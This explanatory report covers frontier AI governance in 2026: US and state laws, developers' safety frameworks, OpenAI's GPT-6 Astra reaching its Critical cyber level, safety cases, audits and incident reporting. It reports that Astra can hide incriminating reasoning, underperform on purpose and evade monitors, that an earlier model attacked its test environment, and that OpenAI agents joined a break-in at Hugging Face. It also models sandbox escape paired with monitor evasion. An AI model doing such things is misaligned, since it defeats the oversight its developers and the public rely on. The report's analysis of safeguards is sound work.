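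Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. On the current count, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, so a bill that protects the stronger ones has little chance unless Trump gets something else in return or changes his mind after another serious incident.

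Axios reported in June that, if Democrats won the House, their party's own AI framework would be a more likely starting point than Trahan's bill. Some cooperation between the parties is possible. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican, has more than two dozen House members and plans to help write legislation.

If Congress and the president cannot agree, the state laws will remain in force unless a court strikes them down. Companies that want a single national rule therefore have a reason to accept stricter federal duties in exchange. The pressure on them may grow, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and can pass frontier AI laws there without Republican votes.

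## What have AI developers committed themselves to?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework in which they promise to test their models for certain dangerous abilities and to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a set level. Each company chooses the abilities, sets the levels and decides whether to release the model. METR proposed the practice in 2023, before California's law, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework.

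### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks follow the same steps:

1. *Choose the dangers.* The developer picks abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. *Set thresholds.* It describes in advance how much of each ability would call for stronger safeguards.
3. *Test the model.* Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, typically during training, before release and again afterwards.
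4. *Apply safeguards.* Some prevent users from misusing the model, while others prevent thieves from copying the weights.
5. *Decide.* Senior staff judge whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, to continue developing it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability and sets two relatively specific thresholds for each.

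| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets by itself |
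| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Automates AI research fully, for example by making progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its High capability threshold without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

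An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and advises OpenAI's management, which makes the decision. A board committee oversees the process. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

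OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

### The five frameworks compared

| Developer and version | Main risks | Thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Capability thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons | Anthropic's leadership; the policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports |
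| OpenAI, v2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees |
| Google DeepMind, v3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | Critical capability levels | Google's internal governance bodies |
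| Meta, v2 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological threats; cyberattacks; loss of control | Based on specific catastrophic outcomes in each area | Meta's management |
| xAI (June 2026) | Abuse by users; dangerous tendencies of the model; dual-use abilities | Based on measurements of the model's behaviour | xAI's management |

The thresholds measure different things. OpenAI asks what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from possible disasters and works back to the abilities that could cause them. xAI looks at individual behaviours, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) counts a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past its refusals) as a risk alongside its offensive cyber skills.

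These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a coding agent is very good at writing attack code but almost always refuses. A test of its ability would put it above a cyber threshold, while a test of how often attackers get it to comply would make it look safe. A developer needs both results, because refusals offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights.

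Google DeepMind's latest revision requires stronger protection against theft. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to the second level of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. The analysis supports the change but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

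Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 tied each model to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a fixed package of safeguards. If a model had passed the next capability threshold, Anthropic could deploy it only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checking that the model did not need stronger ones. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the old levels in an appendix. Its main text sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap for Anthropic's own planned safety work, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them.

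A Risk Report can be better than a fixed package at taking account of how several safeguards work together. However, an outsider can more easily check whether a company has installed a listed safeguard than whether its argument is sound.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it concluded that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, might be Critical. Because Astra was still in development, the finding first affected work inside the company. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. When an alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI estimated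 that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. A model counts as Critical in cyber if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish by itself.

The testers began with ExploitBench, in which a model writes attack code for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

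Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

This evidence supports the first test better than the second. OpenAI still had to decide what "many" systems meant, and its published examples cover only a few. It could have saved itself a great deal of work by arguing that they were not enough. The result shows that a threshold can place a real burden on a company even when the company has room to interpret it in its own favour.

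OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September even though the model had reached Critical, after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received it first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. They did not get the model's full cyber abilities, which OpenAI planned to give to a small group of testers and then to defenders in Daybreak Blue, one of its access programmes for security work.

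For everyone else, much depends on refusals and filters. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. Refusals alone would still be a poor safeguard for a Critical model, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. In practice the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters, monitors accounts and makes the model refuse more requests from users it considers risky.

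Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own systems.

OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It set traps in a simulated hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model could also pass by recognising the trap.

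OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without detection, and when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. Because Astra was following instructions, the results do not show that it would do these things on its own, but they do show a weakness in one of the safeguards on which the case for release depended.

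In November, OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical. It gave the model only to vetted customers, for work such as authorised attacks on their own systems. OpenAI used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that went against the company's interest. But it objects that OpenAI set the threshold, designed the scale and assessed the model, so nobody outside can tell whether "Critical" matches any other developer's level. Access to the full model would let outsiders repeat the tests. To compare developers, the developers would also have to agree on what the levels mean.

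### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people make existing weapons and CB-2 if it can significantly help them make novel ones. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released the model.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in biology and chemistry, where its High level covers known threats and part of its Critical level covers new ones. A CB-1 finding is therefore closer to OpenAI's High than to the Critical finding for Astra, although the two companies' tests differ.

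Many more people have the basic training to try to make a known weapon than could design a new one, so safeguards at CB-1 must withstand attempts by many users. A new weapon would probably require skilled people and money, but existing vaccines, treatments and detectors might not work against it.

The two findings also need different evidence. Specialists can check the model's answers about a known weapon against what they already know. They have no existing knowledge to check against when a weapon does not exist, so they have to judge, without building it, whether the idea would work.

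One convincing demonstration can show that a model has reached either threshold. A finding that it hasn't depends on how hard the testers tried and how well they imagined what a skilled team would do with the model. The CB-2 result for Opus 5.5 is therefore less certain than the CB-1 result, and Anthropic may have to revisit it as users find better ways to work with the model.

### Safety cases before training

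A decision made just before release cannot prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Under a safety framework, a developer usually checks whether a model has passed a threshold and whether the matching safeguards are in place. In a safety case,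 the developer has to make a claim, give evidence and show how the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that a training run will not lead to an undetected break-in at another company. It might support the claim with three estimates:

- The model tries to leave its sandbox in 1 run out of 100.
- The sandbox fails in 1 attempt out of 100.
- The monitors miss 1 escape out of 100.

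If these failures are independent, an undetected escape will happen in one run in a million. But a model clever enough to break the sandbox may also be clever enough to fool the monitors. If the monitors miss half of its escapes, the risk rises 50-fold, to 1 in 20,000. A reviewer who saw only three reassuring test results could easily overlook this. A good safety case would have to address it, and the findings about Astra's chain of thought suggest that the problem is real.

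OpenAI's guidelines cover both technical safeguards and how a company makes decisions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main technical safeguards. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the run cannot continue. They should use their own models to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

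Under OpenAI's proposed principles, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. They would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

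A veto for each reviewer is stronger than a majority vote, because one person with serious doubts is enough. But all the reviewers work for the developer and know how a delay would hurt the company. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need other checks for a model's first training run and for its use inside or outside the company.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Engineers understand how an aircraft wing fails much better than anyone understands why a model behaves as it does. Feakins and his co-authors also criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz is unsure whether OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks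 that, if fully implemented, it would be a very large improvement on current practice.

By November at least part of the plan was in effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI now also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

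On 1 December InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a broader proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would agree on common capability limits, and each would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its model passed a limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore fail to cover some of the models that have improved most. OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the limits.

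### Where the frameworks go beyond the law, and where they ask less

The developers' frameworks go furthest beyond the law in what they require once a model reaches a capability threshold. SB 53 prescribes no safeguards for such a model, whereas OpenAI's framework requires them for releasing a High model or developing a Critical one. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws require a safety case before a training run. Several companies also track whether their models can automate AI research, which the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not mention.

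In other places, the frameworks are less strict. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher than California's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI agent acting on its own attacked a hospital network and 200 patients died, the attack would meet California's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's.

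Developers' frameworks can also cover fewer risks than the EU's Code or the state laws. OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, and Meta's framework includes chemical and biological threats but not nuclear ones. The EU's Code covers both manipulation and nuclear threats, and the state laws cover nuclear weapons.

OpenAI handles this difference with two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, addresses the legal requirements of California and the EU, and covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. This division makes administrative sense, but it may leave some of the strongest promises without legal force. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53 binds it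 only to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. California might reply that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 separately forbids.

xAI uses a single document. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) stated that it complied with California's law and promised numerical thresholds. The June 2026 version also borrows terms from the EU's Code. With one document, there is less doubt about which promises count, but a company may be more reluctant to include any that the law does not require.

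### Can a company be bound by rules it can rewrite?

The main objection to safety frameworks is that a company can change them when they become inconvenient. Critics often cite OpenAI's 2025 revision. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after the revision, OpenAI could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

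The last of these changes is the hardest to defend. If every company lowered its standards to match the least careful one, the frameworks would provide little protection when competition was strongest. OpenAI argues that withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. That may be true of a single model, but releasing a second dangerous model still gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to bypass.

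A framework can also be too vague to commit a developer to much. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organised than the old one, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared several companies' frameworks with risk management in fields such as aviation and finance.

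The companies reply that the evidence changes too quickly for fixed rules. Microsoft expects its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to be "revised significantly over time" as models and the science of managing their risks develop. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about its policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and rewrote the policy to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy then went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months.

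This reply is partly convincing. Before July 2026, OpenAI relied heavily on sandboxes, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that this was a mistake. A company that had to keep its old rules could not have corrected it. Google DeepMind's higher security standard is also a revision, and few critics would want the company to reverse it.

But the need to learn justifies some changes much better than others. New evidence that a safeguard fails is a good reason to strengthen the rules immediately. A company that wants to weaken a rule because the danger was smaller than expected should be able to publish evidence of that. It has a much weaker case if the only new fact is that its next model would break the rule. A company could limit this problem by applying stricter rules at once, but weaker ones only to models it has not yet begun training. It could still correct its mistakes, but it could not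 lower the standard for a model after seeing the results.

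## Who checks the developer's work?

Developers usually choose and pay the people who check their work. The main exception is the European Commission, which can evaluate a model whether or not the developer agrees. Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to have an outside audit, starting in 2028. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one.

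| Check | Test or audit | Who chooses the checker | Access | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the EU's Code | Test | Developer | The model with the fewest safeguards, plus technical details where appropriate | AI Office | Developer must weigh it when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| Commission evaluation under Article 92 | Mainly a test | Commission | The model and, if necessary, its source code | Commission | Commission can order changes or restrict the model |
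| Illinois audit | Audit | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | State and public, with redactions | Nothing automatic; the state can sue |
| Verification under California's SB 813 | Either | Developer, if it wants one | By agreement | By agreement | Nothing prescribed |
| US government testing | Test | Developer decides whether to take part | By agreement | Government and developer | No power to block release |

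### Why a clean audit is not enough

In the European example, a competitor with a small safety margin needs strong safeguards only if its model exploits 13 or more of the 40 test programs. The company's own testers got it to exploit 12, so the company plans an ordinary release. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests in its framework, recorded the results honestly and applied its own rule. It did all three, so it passes the audit.

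Now suppose an external evaluator runs the same 40 programs with better debugging tools and more attempts, and the model exploits 17. The model was already above the threshold when the company tested it, but only a second test could show this because the company's testers had not found the best way to use the model.

Audits find problems that evaluations of the model miss. A company might test a harmless model well but let a manager overrule the safety team without writing down why. An evaluator who sees only the model would notice nothing wrong, but an auditor who reads the company's records could warn that it may handle its next, more dangerous model the same way.

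### External evaluators under the EU's Code

In addition to running their own tests, developers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the chapter, defines an "independent" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its own conclusions.

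Under the chapter, evaluators should get, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought, and internal data such as activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. They also need enough computing power and engineering help to repeat tests and fix bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for most evaluations.

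Developers also must not store or analyse outside evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a company could learn which questions evaluators ask and train the model to do well on them.

There are two exceptions. One applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then go ahead without an evaluator, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In the example, this might mean a larger safety margin.

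The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and nothing else about it should materially increase the risk. This exception makes sense for a slightly cheaper version of an existing model, but a new flagship that exploits 25 programs instead of 12 would not qualify.

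A series of small updates is harder to judge. If a model exploits 12 programs, its successor 13 and the next 14, each increase might look minor. The chapter does not clearly stop a developer from comparing each version only with the one before it, so the model could improve a great deal without a new external test. Comparing every update with the last externally tested version would solve this.

The exceptions came out of a long argument. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft called for independent testing before release and named the AI Office as a possible tester. The European think tank interface wanted third-party assessments by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final search rule closely resembles interface's proposal, but the exception for similar models goes beyond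 it.

The AI Office receives the evaluators' findings in the model report, but a bad finding does not block the release. The developer could argue that the evaluator's test was unrealistic, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether to accept that argument.

### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

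The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to the model. The Commission can then request access through an API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, or by other technical means, including source code. The request must give reasons and a deadline, and the developer can be fined if it refuses. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to run the evaluation.

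For the coding agent in the example, the AI Office might first ask for the full results of the 40-program test. If the developer sent only a summary, officials could demand access and repeat the test themselves. The information requests that developers received in August 2026 could therefore lead to evaluations, although most of them probably will not.

The Commission's evaluation is the most independent check in the table, because the Commission chooses the testers and the developer doesn't pay them. The Commission can also act on what they find, but only for a few models at a time, and each evaluation needs testers at least as skilled as the developer's own staff.

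The chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter raised this problem in July 2025, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. Their model was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulation to enforce. It approaches leading researchers directly, hires quickly and pays far more than a normal government salary, and it has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 38 staff who joined the AI Office in July 2026 will help, but the chairs were just as worried about whether the Commission's recruitment rules would let it attract the best people.

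### Illinois's yearly audits

In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The audit becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The developer picks the auditor, but under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify if it had brought in such specialists for a few earlier jobs.

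The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copies. The developer needs to protect its secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes on 300 pages of test records will find it hard to check them properly.

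The audit report has to cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", and any material deviations, with the reasons for them;
- how the developer could improve its compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the auditor's method, the kind of information it reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The statutory text refers only to compliance with "this Section", which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor has to check whether the framework explains how the company responds to incidents, but not whether the company told the state about a particular break-in on time. A cautious auditor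 would probably check both.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Another section exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

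An unfavorable audit has no automatic consequence. The developer can keep selling the model while it corrects the problem, and the auditor has no duty to warn the state of an emergency. But the attorney general can use the findings to decide whether to sue for a penalty, and Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in other lawsuits. A developer that published a report of a serious failure and then did nothing would have a very weak case in court.

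Illinois can also let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if that law's requirements for audits and incident reports are at least as strict.

### California's rules for auditors

California began by regulating auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a status for expert organisations, and AB 1405, which sets rules for everyone who audits AI controls under state law.

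The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must have expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, so their work could include tests as well as audits. They may charge the developer market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result. They also must not depend on the developer for their operations or management.

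The agency must set procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's designation. Possible grounds include conflicts of interest, false statements in reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

SB 813 expressly doesn't require developers to use a verification organisation. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, is therefore too generous in calling it a landmark law that establishes independent third-party evaluations. For now, the law's main practical effect is to help companies, insurers and courts tell competent evaluators from bad ones.

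Earlier drafts gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. In one version, a developer could have used its model's certificate as a defence against a claim for injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

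The final version seems right while verification methods are so new. A strong legal shield would have brought verification organisations more customers, but it would also have made a lenient certificate very valuable. If an AI agent had locked a hospital's records, the hospital might then have lost its case against the developer because a test had missed the danger. However, a developer that expects verification to help little in court may decide not to pay for it.

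AB 1405 is stricter about who can work as an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without joining a public register. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The main rules are:

- Auditors can't have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and can't audit their own earlier work.
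- Someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months can't take part in its audit.
- Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
- The report must state the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years.

Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Auditors' employees can report violations without retaliation. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

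The first version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted text drops this ban, so an auditor could accept a job with the developer immediately after signing a favourable report. The hope of such a job could give an auditor a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has discussed one beforehand.

Neither law creates a duty to be audited, and SB 53 doesn't either. California will therefore have detailed rules for auditors but perhaps few frontier audits. Illinois will have audits but no register of auditors, and its first audits are due up to a year before California's register opens. The two systems would work better together, and a developer could reasonably ask one firm to check its framework for both states, since the frameworks cover the same ten subjects.

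### Federal testing and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government checks developers' work mainly by testing models. In August 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release.

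Unlike a private evaluator, CAISI doesn't depend on the developer for income, and it can work with government specialists who know classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. But its agreements with developers are voluntary and give it no power to stop a release. If CAISI found that a model could design a dangerous new attack, it could warn the developer and other officials, but those officials would have to rely on persuasion or on laws written for other purposes. The voluntary early access in the June 2026 order has the same limitation.

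The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit for large developers would be much like Illinois's. Its licensed verifiers for very large developers would be a stronger check, because the government would receive their findings at the same time as the company, so the company couldn't soften them first.

The June discussion draft already included licensed verifiers, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. The firm adds that Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs state officials to study whether a similar system would work there. California's verification organisations have the same name as those in the June draft, but only the federal proposal would require developers to retain them.

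### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, who work within the company instead of testing a model just before release. OpenAI pledged to do the same.

Embedding could fix a weakness of most other outside checks, which come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, when no regulator or customer had the model. Someone working alongside the engineers could ask why the safeguards were off, look at the sandbox and see the warning signs in the records.

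The same closeness could make evaluators less independent. They would depend on the company's staff for daily access and might hold back criticism for fear of losing their place. Bank regulators face a similar problem when they station examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't send them away.

The value of the pledges will depend on their terms. Embedded evaluators should be able to examine any training run, including one the company would rather not discuss, and to report a serious danger to the government without the company's approval. They also need to be appointed for a fixed period, so that the company can't end the arrangement after an awkward finding. Without these protections, they would be less independent and closer to consultants.

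### Obstacles to independent checks

*Few people are qualified to evaluate the models.* Evaluators need to understand both how models behave and how an attack on a hospital or a laboratory would work. They qualify under the Code if they have a relevant doctorate, have designed a widely used test, or have three years' experience in the field. Many people who meet these criteria already work for the developers.

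Evaluation firms also have few potential customers. The chapter's chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the heavier EU duties. An evaluation firm can't easily hire 50 specialists if it might have two clients next year. This is the best argument for compulsory checks with a long lead time, because a firm that knows Illinois audits will begin in 2028 can start recruiting now. Similarly, interface argued that a default requirement in the Code would give new evaluators the certainty to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit them.

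*There is no agreed standard for these audits.* Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts. Those standards can help an auditor decide how to sample records or document a conflict of interest, but not how many attempts a tester should give a coding agent before concluding that it can't break into a power grid. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

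Without an agreed pass mark, two competent auditors could assess the same company and disagree. Under SB 813, California must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. The engineers know the technology best, but they have a reason to prefer standards their employers already meet. A sensible first step would be to standardise what every report must disclose, such as the number of attempts, the tools used and the safeguards switched off. That would make results comparable even before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

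Developers pay their own auditors. All the audit rules forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor still has a reason to please a client it wants to keep. Suppose a firm's only income is $3 million a year from each of three developers. A harsh report could cost it a third of that income if the client hires somebody else next year. Illinois law allows the fee because it is ordinary payment for the work. The Code's ban on financial dependence may be stricter, and the AI Office could reasonably decide that an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer isn't independent.

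A government could choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on developers. Illinois already charges large developers for running its oversight system, so it would not need an entirely new way to collect the money. But officials may choose badly or slowly in a field they don't know well. It would be simpler to let the developer choose an auditor from an approved list for a fixed term, such as three years, and require the state's consent to dismiss it. The auditor could then publish at least two critical reports without immediately losing the client.

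Confidentiality limits who can learn from a check. A full report might describe how to get past a model's filters, which is a good reason not to publish everything. The developer may also want to keep an embarrassing finding out of court. Legal privilege can keep communications with lawyers secret, and Cooley advises companies to review its role before their first audit.

These are reasons to redact the public version, but much weaker reasons to redact the state's copy. The Illinois law already requires officials to protect sensitive reports on internal use, and it exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests. It could also give the attorney general the full text automatically, as the Code does for the AI Office with safety frameworks. There is a real risk that hackers would steal the reports from the state, but an agency that handles homeland security is familiar with that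 risk.

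## What must be reported when something goes wrong?

The AI Act and the three state laws require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a government office. Most of the laws' definitions of an incident cover only death, injury or severe damage. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face that injured nobody. OpenAI told the AI Office about it, but analysts disagree about whether the AI Act required a report. California's emergency officials said that SB 53 did not require one.

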